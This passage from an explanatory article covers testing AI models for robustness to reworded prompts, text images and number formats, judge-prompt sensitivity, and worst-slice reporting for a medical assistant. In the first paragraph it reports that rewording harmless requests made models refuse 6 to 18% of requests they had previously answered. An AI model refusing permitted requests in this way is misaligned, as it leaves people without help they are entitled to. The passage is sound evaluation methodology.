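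The last column can only rise as forms are added, so the test needs a control that repeats the original prompts. Zhou and colleagues repeated them five times for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero. DeepSeek-V3's wording nearly always changed, but no response from either model went from safe to unsafe. This is good evidence that the changed prompts caused the new failures in these two models. They didn't run this control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap. They also found that rewording harmless requests made models refuse 6 to 18% of those they had answered before, so a fair test has to include harmless requests.

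To test encoding itself, developers could compare typed prompts with pictures of the same text at several sizes. They could also take prompts that contain numbers, rewrite the numbers in other national formats, and rerun them. The judge should receive the original typed prompt each time, so that it doesn't share the model's difficulty in reading the input, and its instructions must not change. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only the judge prompt moved DeepSeek-V3's measured rate of harmful responses between 13.3% and 37.5%.

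The published result should include the score on the worst slice and its uncertainty. Suppose the lab testers have 400 reports that call for urgent care, each in five forms. The assistant misses 4 of the typed reports (1%) but 14 of the German scans (3.5%), its worst result. An ordinary 95% interval for the scans runs from 2.1% to 5.8%. Because the testers picked the worst of five forms, they should use a 99% interval instead, which runs from 1.8% to 6.7%. The average miss rate over all five forms could be well under 2%, which would hide the problem.

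### Closed models and failures beyond the list

For most commercial models, outsiders have to infer the encoding. Bie and colleagues did this by adding one digit at a time and checking the companies' token counters. Token counts don't always show where the text is split, and they don't show how a service resizes images. Testing a range of image sizes can give hints about the resizing.

The app around the model may also shrink photos before uploading them, so the lab testers should send some reports through the finished product and not only through the model's programming interface. The company behind the model can change its encoding without notice, and rerunning a small set of paired reports every week would help reveal such a change.

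Paired tests can't reveal a failure that affects every version equally. If the app shrinks all pictures to the same small size, the decimal point may disappear from every version, and the model will give the same wrong answer each time. When a model fails a question at every size, Schild and de Melo attribute the failure to faulty reasoning, but a detail lost in all the versions would produce the same pattern. Comparing the model's answers with correct answers written by people can catch some of these cases, as can directional tests that move the decimal point.

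Other failures appear only in combinations that nobody tried, such as a German report photographed at an angle in poor light. The best protection is to regularly take a random sample of the reports patients send, with their consent, and have people check them by hand. Even if they find no errors in 1,000 reports, the failure rate could still be 0.3% by the 3/n rule. The sample would also show which file types, image sizes and number formats are missing from the test.
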